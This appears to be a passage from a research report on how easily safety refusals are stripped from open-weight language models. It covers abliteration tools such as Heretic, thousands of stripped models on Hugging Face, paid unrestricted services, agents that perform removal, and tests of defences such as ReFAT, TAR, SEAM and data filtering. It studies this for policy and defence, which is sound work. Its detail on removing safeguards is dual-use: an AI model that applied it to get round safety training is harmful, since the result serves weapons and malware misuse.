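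## Ready-made copies, paid services and AI agents in 2026

Someone who downloads a model that another person has already edited doesn't have to run Heretic or interpret its two scores. Of the six inputs that removal requires, they need only a computer that can run the model and some judgement about whether it works. Ordinary users, the lowest of the five tiers, can therefore obtain a stripped model. By 2026 they could also rent one by the month or ask an AI agent to strip one.

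### Thousands of edited models

Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026, the US broadcaster NPR reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Abliterated models outnumbered those whose safeguards were removed by other methods, according to the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. Fine-tuning was first used to remove safeguards about a year before abliteration, so abliteration caught up quickly, at least among models whose uploaders say how they made them.

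*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) had found 8,608 repositories by September 2025, eight months before NPR gave its lower figure. NPR counted only abliterated models, while Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for 18 words and parts of words, including "roleplay". Some of the results are probably models for interactive fiction that still have their safeguards, and many others lost theirs through fine-tuning rather than abliteration.

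Like the 500 uploads of July 2024, both totals count repositories rather than separate edits. *One Pass to Break Them All* (Orr, 2026), a paper from the AI security company Alice, mentions one uploader who had contributed 187 compressed versions of such models.

Download figures are even harder to interpret. In March 2026 Orr put total downloads of all models tagged "abliterated" at over 3.5 million. Two months later Weidmann said that models made with Heretic alone had 13 million downloads. Some of the Heretic models may not carry the tag. The two men may also have used different figures, because Hugging Face publishes one for the past month and another for all time, although Orr calls his total cumulative.

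Neither figure measures the number of users. As Sokhansanj explains, someone who starts a model on a newly rented computer may have to download it again, which inflates the count. A company that serves a model to thousands of customers may download it only once, and some repositories have no visible download count.

More than half of the modified models Sokhansanj found were in a file format designed for consumer hardware. In tests, a selection of the modified models complied with an average of 74.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 18.8% for unmodified models. Smaller models, which can run on modest computers, are less capable, but versions with 14 billion weights sometimes complied as often as versions with 70 billion, or more often.

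An average of 74% also means that many of these models still refuse some requests, so the label on a download doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. Orr tested one community model whose makers had fine-tuned it to drop its restrictions, and it refused 47 of 110 harmful requests. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports on a pilot benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, in which two ready-made stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

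A user who is disappointed with a model can download another, which takes time but no skill. Hidden damage is a bigger problem, because the person who edited the model could have compared it with the original, while the person who downloads it often has only the uploader's description.

### The Financial Times test

The best-known evidence that an unskilled person could also do the editing comes from tests that the Financial Times conducted with Alice and published in May 2026. The Irish Times carried the full article as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The Financial Times used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes "without any specialist hardware". The edited model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison.

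The article doesn't specify who ran the tool, what help that person had, which machine they used or how large the model was. Orr's paper, which describes a trial that Alice ran by itself two months earlier, gives more detail.

| | Financial Times test | Alice's own trial |
|---|---|---|
| Models edited | Llama 3.3 | Six, including Llama 3.1 8B |
| Size in weights | Not stated | 8 to 30 billion |
| Machine | No "specialist hardware" | One "consumer machine" |
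| Time | Under 10 minutes | Under an hour for all six |
| Who did it | Not stated | Alice's chief technology officer, with a collaborator at New York University |

Meta released Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB at the usual 16 bits each. Even at four bits they take up about 35 GB, more than the 24 GB of memory on an RTX 3090. According to Weidmann, Heretic needs about 45 minutes on that card for a model roughly a ninth of the size. It is therefore hard to believe that an ordinary home computer could handle the full model in ten minutes.

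Several explanations are possible. The newspaper may have used a smaller model derived from Llama 3.3, or rented a powerful GPU online and not considered it specialist hardware. It may have stopped the search after a few trial edits, or counted only the time spent at the keyboard. Any of these would still be a real result, but what a novice would need to repeat it would differ considerably. The test is not good evidence that a beginner can strip the safeguards from a 70-billion-weight model at home.

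People have also added to the claim when repeating it. The law firm Akerman told its clients that the tool needed "only a standard laptop", a detail that is not in the article. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told NPR that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 could run such software. A laptop at that price rarely has a GPU with enough memory for even an 8-billion-weight model.

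Alice's own trial is stronger evidence about what the tool does. Orr ran Heretic on its default settings and gave each model 110 harmful requests before and after the edit. An AI judge classified the responses, people checked its classifications, and partial answers counted as refusals. This is a more careful measure than Heretic's own search for stock phrases. The five models with safety training complied with 5.8% of requests before the edit and 98.0% after it.

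The trial leaves questions about hardware. Six models in under an hour is less than ten minutes each, several times faster than Young's timed runs on data-centre GPUs. A newer version of Heretic might explain some of the difference. The "consumer machine" may also have been an expensive one, because the largest of the six models fills about 60 GB at 16 bits. That is too much for a gaming card, though it fits on some Apple computers, whose processors and graphics share memory.

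Orr warns that results may differ for models of 70 billion weights or more, and that the trial measured compliance, not whether the answers were correct. Orr is less careful in Alice's blog post about the trial, *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), writing that any teenager in the world could download a stripped model and immediately get detailed instructions for making drugs or weapons. It is fair to say that any teenager could download such a model, but the claim about instructions depends on whether they work, which the trial did not test.

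Neither trial is good evidence of how novices would do. Orr is a technologist at a company that tests AI models. The Financial Times may have used a reporter who had never opened a terminal or a data journalist who programs every day, and either way it was working with a security company that knew the tool well. A newspaper is also more likely to publish a success than a failure. The newspaper's test shows that someone outside an AI laboratory could remove a model's safeguards, which would have been more surprising in 2023, but one success can't show how often other people would fail.

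Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removing safeguards had become "much easier for the average person". He is probably right, but this is an expert's impression, and nobody seems to have published a study that tests it. Such a study would be inexpensive. Researchers could recruit a few dozen people who have never trained a model, give them the tool and an ordinary computer for an afternoon, and count how many end up with a working model.

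Weidmann also told the newspaper that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He wrote the tool, so his speed doesn't show what a beginner could do. But beginners can wait for someone like him to upload an edited copy, which for a popular model of moderate size could happen the day the model is released.

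### Renting a stripped model

The largest open-weight models are too big to run on any home computer, even if somebody else has already removed their safeguards. Hadley gives the example of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, and calls its size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". He argues that this barrier disappears once somebody with enough computers runs a version without safeguards for customers.

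Companies already do this with other large models. Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, California, that began in 2025, runs stripped models on its own computers and sells access through abliteration.ai. At the end of August 2026 it launched a model based on Z.AI's GLM-5.3, according to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026). In October it launched a cheaper one based on a DeepSeek model (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*). By then several other companies were also offering stripped models.

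In May 2026 the company's price list, *Pricing*, included a plan for individual developers at $20 a month for about 6.7 million tokens. Subscribers need to know only how to open an account and type into a web page, whereas Lermen and colleagues, who had a budget of $200 in 2023, needed to know how to train a model. As with MPack, the break-in kit of 2006, customers pay for someone else's expertise, though at a much lower price.

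The customer also has to trust the seller about quality. Abliteration's website says that the edit changes nothing else and that the original model's reasoning and coding "carry over unchanged". Young's tests on smaller models show that such a claim can be nearly true or badly wrong, depending on the model and the edit. A subscriber could put the same questions to the original GLM-5.3 through another service and compare the answers, but a beginner is unlikely to think of doing so.

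Unlike a downloaded file, a hosted service has an operator who can set limits. A spokesperson told Wright that Abliteration's models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Business customers can add their own rules to make the service refuse or rewrite certain requests, according to the company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*. The company presents its product as a tool for security testers, researchers and government contractors whose legitimate work other models refuse.

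The limits still allow many harmful uses. Wright mentions a TechCrunch test in which the company's AI accepted requests to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen. The company also advertises that by default it keeps no record of customers' questions or the model's answers, which makes it harder to discover misuse afterwards. But it can still close an account, and a court or regulator can give it orders. An unskilled person who rents access gets a far more capable model than a home computer could run, but has less privacy than with a downloaded model and can lose access.

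The home page also offers machine-written training data, including examples that other models refuse to write. Users of the fine-tuning toolkits had to supply almost all the data themselves, so this could save some of that work too, although buyers would still have to know which examples were good.

### Asking an agent to do it

Some agent products now include safeguard removal as an optional skill. Nous Research, for example, gives its Hermes agent instructions for removing a model's safeguards when a user asks in ordinary words. Such an agent can run the commands and handle the error messages, which is most of what separates a network administrator from an ordinary user on the scale used here.

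How often this works for a beginner is unknown, and the agents in *PostTrainBench* made some mistakes that a beginner would struggle to notice. An agent also can't add memory to the user's computer. For a popular model, downloading a finished copy is simpler and more reliable, so agents probably matter most to someone who wants a model that nobody has stripped and uploaded yet.

### What the responses would change

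Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that its own open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses what a model can do before releasing it and withholds any version that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk.

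Both companies take their precautions before publishing a model. Nobody outside Meta can remove the safeguards from a model it withholds, however skilled they are. Once Meta publishes a model, its evaluation no longer restricts ordinary users, who can use an edited copy for anything the model is capable of below the threshold for catastrophe.

Meta seems to have tried to remove some copies. In May 2026 a firm acting for Meta sent the Heretic project a legal notice, and the project took down the versions of Llama in the repositories it controlled, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* gives the same account, but both probably rely on the project's own statement. The notice would have made little difference to ordinary users, because many other people have uploaded versions of Llama with the safeguards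 removed.

GitHub, where Weidmann publishes Heretic, told the Financial Times that it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks. It allows source code that could be used to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps the security community. Heretic can presumably stay on GitHub under that policy.

Removing Heretic would mainly affect people who want to edit a model themselves. Ordinary users would notice only if new ready-made copies stopped appearing, which seems unlikely. Techyon reports that the project responded to Meta's notice by putting a duplicate of its code on a site in Germany and that it planned to add others.

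Hugging Face has much more influence over people who can't remove safeguards themselves, because they depend on finding a ready-made copy. Stokel-Walker reports that the site's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model stripped of its refusals wasn't necessarily designed for any of those purposes, so most such models appear to be allowed.

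In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber operations. Another version stripped of its safeguards, from the same uploader, stayed online, though users must accept conditions before downloading the files. Models that other people advertise for cyberattacks also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one model and not the others.

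This removal changed almost nothing for an unskilled person, because close substitutes were available on the same website and accepting conditions takes no expertise. Uploaders can also easily get around a policy that depends on how they describe their models, by changing the description and leaving the weights as they are.

A ban on all models with their safeguards removed would have a much larger effect. Sokhansanj found that the top 5% of uploaders accounted for over 60% of downloads, so Hugging Face could interrupt most of the traffic by acting against a small number of accounts. Other people could upload the models again, there or elsewhere, and Weidmann told NPR that he was preparing in case platforms took them down. But ordinary users would then have to hear about another site and decide whether to trust its files, and some would give up.

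The main argument against a ban is that it would also take the models away from people with good reasons to use them. Schwartz and Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, told NPR about such uses, including cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Weidmann's broader objection is that a few companies would decide what everyone else may ask. The first argument is stronger than it may seem, because a small police force, unlike a skilled security researcher, probably couldn't strip a model without Hugging Face's help. Requiring users to prove who they are before downloading would be a compromise, but it would also deter legitimate users who value privacy.

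Members of the US House of Representatives saw models stripped of their safeguards at a demonstration hosted by NCITE in April 2026. *The Threat Congress Just Saw Isn't New* (Bluhm, 2026), an article from the security company HiddenLayer, reports that the models produced detailed guidance for mass-casualty attacks within seconds. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that it was frightening how readily available this was on "kind of the black market", though NPR pointed out that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets.

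The mistake matters for policy because police can try to shut down a black market, but these models are on a well-known website whose operator decides what to host. The demonstration also used models that researchers had prepared in advance, so it showed the legislators what a stripped model will say but not how hard it is to make one. It did fairly represent what an ordinary user can get from a finished copy.

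By September the demonstration had not led to any federal rule that would affect such a user. Wright reports that the Trump administration had introduced a framework under which the largest American developers voluntarily submit new models for a government safety check, but that it exempts open-source models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

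Hosted services would be easier to regulate than downloads. Hadley proposes extending legal duties to the websites that store models and the companies that run them, and requiring those companies to check customers who use stripped models at scale. Such a rule could be a real obstacle for someone with no skill who wants a model too large for their own computer, since that person has to go through a company. But "at scale" would leave out a customer on a $20 plan, and Hadley expects that a service could operate from a country with permissive laws and accept anyone with an account.

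## Whether resistant models bring the need for skill back

Ready-made copies and hosted services exist only for models whose safeguards somebody has managed to remove, and a tool that works on one year's models may fail on the next year's. If it does, removing safeguards again takes people who understand the method, at least until one of them fixes the tool. Heretic's author, Weidmann, thinks this has partly happened. Young quotes him as saying that standard abliteration usually works easily on older models but "tends to be woefully inadequate" on the latest ones.

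Weidmann responded with a new method, arbitrary-rank ablation, which is now the default in Heretic 2.0. For each weight matrix it edits, the program calculates a correction, similar in form to LoRA's BA, that is meant to make the matrix's output for harmful requests resemble its output for harmless ones, while leaving the output for harmless requests unchanged. Because the method doesn't look for a refusal direction, it can in principle remove refusals that don't depend on a single one. Weidmann had a motive to think the old method was failing, since he had written its replacement, and nobody had tested his claim independently.

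### Five pairs of older and newer models

Young tested it in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same developer. Heretic 2.0 edited every model with three or four direction-based methods and with the new one. Each search was limited to 100 trial edits. Young then chose the edit that left the fewest refusals among those with a KL divergence of 0.1 or less.

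The test used 972 harmful requests that Young had set aside. WildGuard, a classifier not used in the search, labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Young counted removal as harder if, after editing, the newer model refused more of the requests than the older one. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After Heretic 2.0's new method |
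|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

There is no general trend toward resistance in these results. Some of the increases also reflect a newer model that refused more to begin with, as both newer Qwen models did.

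Chance could also explain most of the differences. Heretic's search starts from random trials, so two runs on the same model can end with different edits. Young ran every search twice for the smallest pair, and the share of requests refused changed between runs by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. With the new method, the 14.2-point gap in the last row fell to zero on the second run.

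From these repeats, Young put the standard deviation of a single run at about 9.2 points. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 13 points, so two single runs have to differ by about 26 points before the difference can be distinguished from noise. The figures for direction-based edits are less noisy because they are averages over several methods. For an average of three methods, the threshold falls to about 15 points.

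By that calculation, four of the differences in the table stand out: the direction-based increases for OLMo and the small Qwen pair, and the new method's results for the large Qwen pair and, barely, Gemma. But the calculation assumes that results are equally noisy at every level of refusal, and a model that refuses about half of all requests has much more room to vary than one that refuses almost none. When Young allowed for this, only OLMo's increase of 36.9 points still stood out. Ten repeated searches were too few to show which assumption is right.

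OLMo is therefore the best case for Weidmann's claim. The two OLMo models refused almost equally often before editing, but one direction-based method left the older model refusing 3.6% of requests and the newer one, Olmo 3.1, refusing 65.0%. The new method left Olmo 3.1 refusing only 10.8%, so whatever made it resistant to the old kind of edit gave it little protection from the new kind. Young mentions one possible cause of the resistance but didn't measure it. In a much smaller OLMo model, refusals with more varied openings were harder to remove as a single direction.

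An auditor who tried only one direction-based edit of Gemma 4 would have called the model highly resistant, because it still refused 90.1% of requests, slightly more than before the edit. The new method left it refusing only 0.6%. The result also depended on which requests were used. The average increase of 4.7 points came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. The newer Gemma refused less than the older one on the other 772 requests, which came from public collections.

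### What a user of the tool would have seen

Heretic 2.0 uses the new method by default. On Young's measure, the method left four of the five newer models refusing between 0.6% and 18.9% of requests, and Qwen3.8 refusing 40.4%. A beginner who got the Qwen3.8 result might not know what to try next, so some need for skill came back for one of the five models.

It needn't have stopped them, because a better copy was already available. Young also tested eight stripped models published by other people. One based on Qwen3.8 refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for the best of Young's own edits, and one based on Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Their average scores on tests of ability stayed within a point of the originals'. The refusals that remained in Young's edits were therefore partly due to the limits of 100 trials and a strict cap on divergence, and people who set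 their own limits had done better.

A search with the new method took a median of 81 minutes on one of the larger models, compared with 18 for a direction-based method, using a data-centre GPU with 141 GB of memory. The extra time adds to the hardware cost but requires no more skill or effort from the user.

Heretic's own count of refusals, which is based on phrases, was a poor guide for a user with one model. Young had expected it to miss many refusals that the judge would catch, but over 42 edited models it averaged half a point higher than the judge's count. On individual models the two counts differed by about seven points, and these differences cancelled out in the average.

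The phrase count was more misleading about the trend. By that count, the new method left an average of 20 more refusals per 100 requests on the newer model of each pair than on the older one. The automatic judge, WildGuard, found almost no average difference on the held-out requests. Someone who relied on the tool's count would have concluded that newer models were much harder to strip of their safeguards. WildGuard could be wrong too, since nobody has checked it against human readers on edited models, but a second automatic judge agreed with it far more closely than the phrase count did.

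### Training that spreads or rebuilds refusal

None of these pairs shows what a developer could achieve by training a model to resist. Several research teams have tried to make refusal harder to isolate.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) observe in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* that most refusals are short and sound alike. They suspect this is why refusal leaves such a concentrated trace in a model's activations, so they trained models on longer refusals with three parts: a neutral overview of the topic, the refusal, and an ethical reason for it. When asked how to fake an email address for a scam, a model trained this way explains what email spoofing is, then declines to help and explains why. The training set had 4,289 of these refusals and 5,711 ordinary questions and answers.

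Abliteration cut the refusal rates of three ordinary models to between 14% and 21%, but the versions trained on extended refusals still refused between 91% and 97% of harmful requests. Abliteration also damaged these versions more than the ordinary models. The largest, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, fell from 46.4 to 41.8 on a test of general knowledge, and about one in nine of its answers was no longer coherent. The extended-refusal training itself lowered each model's score on the same test by about a point.

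These are strong results against one kind of edit on small models. The team didn't test fine-tuning, and Heretic's automatic search didn't exist yet.

Other defences simulate the attack during training. *Refusal feature adversarial training*, or ReFAT, removes the refusal direction from the model's activations during safety training and trains the model to refuse anyway, so the model has to learn another way to refuse. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) recalculates the direction every few steps, because it shifts as the model learns. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) removes the direction at random during training, so that the model learns to rebuild a refusal partway through. The researchers also tried updating the direction during training, but the result was unstable, so they used one calculated in advance.

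According to Young's review of the field, the first of these methods cut the success rate of attacks on the refusal direction from 53% to 10% on Llama 3 8B, and the second cut attack success by about 95%. Both methods train models to resist the removal of a direction. Young points out that such defences may become less useful if tools stop relying on a direction, as Heretic 2.0 has, and recommends testing them against edits that don't use a direction.

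Young also describes two defences based on deception. One plants false directions for the tool to find, and cut the success rate of a Heretic attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. The other lets somebody remove the refusals, but the model then answers most hazardous requests with falsified information. This is the only defence of the group aimed at the user's judgement. The tool would report success, and a user without expert knowledge of the subject couldn't easily tell that the answers were wrong.

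### Training against tampering

Tamper-resistant training, a broader family of defences, is meant to make a model hard to fine-tune for any harmful purpose. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) explain two examples in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, repeatedly simulates an attack during training. Each time, it fine-tunes the model on harmful examples for a few steps and measures how harmful the result is. It then adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would achieve less. After many rounds, harmful fine-tuning should make slow progress.

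SEAM aims to make fine-tuning a model for harmful answers ruin the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights along a gradient, and SEAM trains the model until the gradient for harmful answers points away from the gradient for ordinary useful ones. Each step an attacker takes toward harmful answers then also makes the model less competent, until it is useless.

Both defences are designed to resist attackers who fine-tune the model, but Kuo and colleagues tested them against abliteration. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each version of Llama 3.1 8B answered before and after the attack, on three public sets of requests.

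| Version of the model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% to 85% | 5% to 97% | 7% to 97% |
| SEAM | 2% to 73% | 0% to 96% | 1% to 93% |
| TAR | 5% to 26% | 4% to 62% | 29% to 33% |

SEAM made very little difference. TAR seems to have held up much better, but another table in the same paper lists the last figure as 77% instead of 33%, so its advantage is uncertain. The figures also overstate the attacker's success, because a request counted as answered if any one of many attempts succeeded. Kuo and colleagues then added simulated abliteration to the training, which reduced the attacks' success by 10% to 20% but left most of the problem in place.

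Their explanation applies to all the defences described so far: none of them removes what the model learned in pretraining, so an attacker only has to find a way to extract it.

*TamperBench*, by researchers at FAR.AI, the University of Waterloo and other institutions, is the largest independent test of such defences. The researchers attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. An automatic grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. All 21 models reached at least 0.74.

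Five of them were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, including ReFAT and TAR. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, the best result of the five, but it had damaged the model before anyone attacked it. The TAR version scored about 18% on the test of knowledge, against about 45% for the ordinary version, a loss few developers would accept in a model they published. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

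The team themselves also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' scores on the knowledge test to below 10%, but the models still produced harmful answers. Larger models were no safer; in a smaller trial, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 under an attack that had brought the 8-billion-weight version to 0.83.

University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) accurately reports that the 21 models' safeguards "could all be defeated". It also describes them as among the most popular open-weight models, which is a little misleading. All 21 have 8 billion weights or fewer, some are base models that never had much safety training, and five are experimental versions of a single model.

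The defences did better against a weak attack, which used short fine-tuning runs on data that was only 2% harmful. Under this attack, one carefully tuned defence cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, though it did almost nothing against the full-strength version. A determined novice would be unlikely to choose data that was 98% harmless, so the weak attack is more like what a careless developer might do. Such defences could therefore be worth having for the school tutoring company that Qi and colleagues imagined, even if they don't stop misuse.

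Developers' claims about these methods should be treated with some caution. *TamperBench* cites a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on tamper resistance often report surviving thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. In tests by outsiders, the best defences lasted several hundred steps.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The remaining defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on the same data, with and without a filter. The filter first looked for technical terms connected with biological threats. One version discarded every document containing two or more of them, about 8% of the total. In another, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering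 took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on the subject and equally well on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on specialist biology text. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and the team put this resistance at more than ten times that of earlier defences. Fine-tuning on harmless text, which quickly undid one of the rival defences, had no effect on the filtered models.

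These were small models with no chat training, and the tests used multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological threats, not on the threats themselves. A filtered model can still use information from a document someone gives it, and no combination of defences withstood the strongest attack tested. Filtering also seems to work only for precise facts. Models trained without toxic text can still become toxic, presumably because rudeness takes no specialist knowledge.

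In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) described OpenAI's attack on its own gpt-oss-120b. They treated removing the model's refusals and making it better at biology and hacking as separate tasks. Removing the refusals was easy. An extra stage of training that rewarded compliance brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's abilities.

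For the second job, the team assumed a different sort of attacker, one with strong training infrastructure, knowledge of machine learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. They assembled biology datasets, some of which they thought a novice could not have built, and trained the model to use a web browser for research. Its biology scores rose considerably, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be under its "High" threshold, on most of the company's internal tests. The extra training barely improved the model's hacking, and no version completed the multi-step tasks in simulated networks without hints.

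OpenAI had also tried a mild form of filtering, roughly halving the amount of some biology data in pretraining. Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model without the reduction. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on half as many papers on a subject may still learn most of it. But readers can't infer much from a developer's statement that it filtered its data until someone has tested the model on the filtered subject.

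The conclusion about gpt-oss concerned a model from August 2025, and stronger open-weight models have come out since. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually cross the threshold.

The two jobs make very different demands on a person, as a comparison by input shows.

| Input | Removing refusals | Supplying missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Built into the tool | Enough of the subject to see what the model lacks |
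| Programming | None beyond running the tool | A toolkit covers simple fine-tuning, but OpenAI used its own training software |
| Data | Example requests, which come with the tool | Thousands of specialist documents |
| Hardware | One GPU for an hour or two | Two data-centre GPUs for 17 hours in *Deep Ignorance*, far more in OpenAI's study |
| Judgement | Whether the model answers and still works | Whether the new answers are true |
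| Repair | Often little | Restoring any general ability lost in long training |

Data is probably the hardest of these. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps takes little computing, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. But they fine-tuned on 24,453 documents from a research collection that, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make. That collection was designed to be fairly harmless. Making a dangerous one would take rarer expertise, and no search over settings can produce facts that are in neither the model nor the data.

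### One expert for everyone

The main argument against relying on the difficulty of removing safeguards is that only one person has to overcome it. If Heretic fails on a new model, someone who understands the problem can change the program, and everyone who installs the next version gets the fix without learning anything. In the most extreme case, Weidmann edited Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. By November 2026, stripped copies of nine of the ten models in Young's study were already public.

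Attackers also gain an advantage over time, because a developer can't strengthen a model that people have already downloaded, while toolmakers can keep improving their tools. Each defence therefore has to withstand every method that anyone invents for as long as the model is worth using. Olmo 3.1, released in December 2025, resisted the older edits well, but within a year a default setting in a free program had removed most of that resistance.

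Despite this strong argument, a defence that only delays the removal of safeguards still has some value. The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, so a defence that held for six months would keep stripped models roughly one generation further back and give defenders six more months to fix the flaws these models can find. No current defence is known to achieve this. The delay would be fairly easy to measure by recording how long after each new model's release a public stripped copy passes an independent test of both compliance and ability.

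Lost quality could also matter, because a tool that damages a model passes the damage on to everyone who uses the tool. The extended-refusal models and SEAM are both meant to become less useful when refusal is removed. A beginner couldn't repair such a model and in many cases wouldn't notice the fault. The newest ordinary models lose little quality when edited. Across Young's 42 edits, average ability changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. With TAR, even honest users get a damaged model.

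Missing knowledge is the best of the three replies, though the argument about one expert applies here too. Someone who collected the right documents and trained a model on them could upload the result and reuse the documents on next year's model. But Weidmann could write Heretic without knowing any biology, whereas restoring missing knowledge takes a specialist in the subject as well as someone who can train models, so far fewer people could do it. The work also has to start again for each subject the developer left out.

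## What easier removal gives an unskilled person

Removing a model's refusals makes it answer more questions but doesn't make it more competent. A model that is weak at chemistry will still attempt a chemistry question, and its answer will be poor. An unskilled person's gain therefore depends on how good the original model was and on whether that person can tell a good answer from a bad one. Most of the figures for models with their refusals removed, including the 98% compliance that Orr measured, cover only whether the model answers.

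### Models that try and fail

Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, measured both with a task whose result they could check. They needed faulty programs to train software that detects security flaws, so they gave models safe programs and asked them to add one common flaw. They tested three code-writing models from the Qwen family on 20 longer programs and 50 short ones, and ran each test three times before and after abliteration.

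| Size of model | Programs | Refused before | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | Longer | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3 billion weights | Short | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| 7 billion weights | Longer | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7 billion weights | Short | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 14 billion weights | Longer | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| 14 billion weights | Short | 100% | 0% | 97% |

After the edit, every model refused less than 2% of the time. The edit greatly changed the largest model, which had refused every request, but made no difference to the smallest, which had rarely refused. The smallest model interpreted the request correctly but often copied the safe program with a comment added, or changed the wrong part.

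The edited models ran on a laptop with no separate GPU, so hardware would not have stopped a beginner, though a lack of knowledge might have. The researchers' prompts named the flaw and told the model how to introduce it, and checking the results also took expertise. At least one of three automatic detectors flagged 473 of the edited models' 630 answers, but all three agreed on only 71 of those, so two of the researchers read every flagged program themselves. A beginner would not have known which detector was right.

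In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) erased the refusal direction in three even smaller Qwen models as the models ran. The share of misuse requests the models answered rose from 10% to 47%, but their average score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Erasing a random direction instead gave a security score of 0.47, so even that small gain may be mostly chance.

Young cites these figures as evidence that a model willing to answer is not necessarily competent. The general point is right, but this experiment is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. The experiment used only ten misuse requests, so across three models the number answered rose from 3 to 14 out of 30. The security tasks were lawful defensive work, such as repairing faulty code, and the models had refused only 17% of them. Removing refusals therefore could not have raised the score on those tasks much,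 however competent the models were. The researchers also did not grade the misuse answers for quality.

The same experiment suggests that fine-tuning raises competence. Training the models with LoRA on 240 examples of security work raised their average score to 0.87, and they answered only 13% of the misuse requests. Some of that gain may come from learning the kind of answer the scoring program rated highly, because on four repair tasks that the team checked by running the code, the pass rate rose from one in four to two in four. Still, someone who wants a model to be good at a particular job probably needs suitable training examples more than an abliteration tool, and users of fine-tuning toolkits have to find those examples themselves.

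An unskilled person could try a jailbreak instead of a stripped model. Young describes an experiment in which researchers made models refuse harmless subjects, then used jailbreaks to get answers. They chose harmless subjects so that they could mark the answers right or wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Young's own edits of recent models changed average ability by a few points at most. The tests were different and 92% is the worst case, but a downloaded model that somebody else has carefully stripped may well give better answers than a jailbreak.

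A stripped model's answers may also sound more confident. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and edited versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model on a decision-making task. The edited versions followed instructions almost as well as the originals, but used fewer words for risk and doubt when describing the weaknesses of their decisions. A beginner often has little besides tone to judge an answer by, while an expert can check its substance.

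### Why the same edit matters more on a larger model

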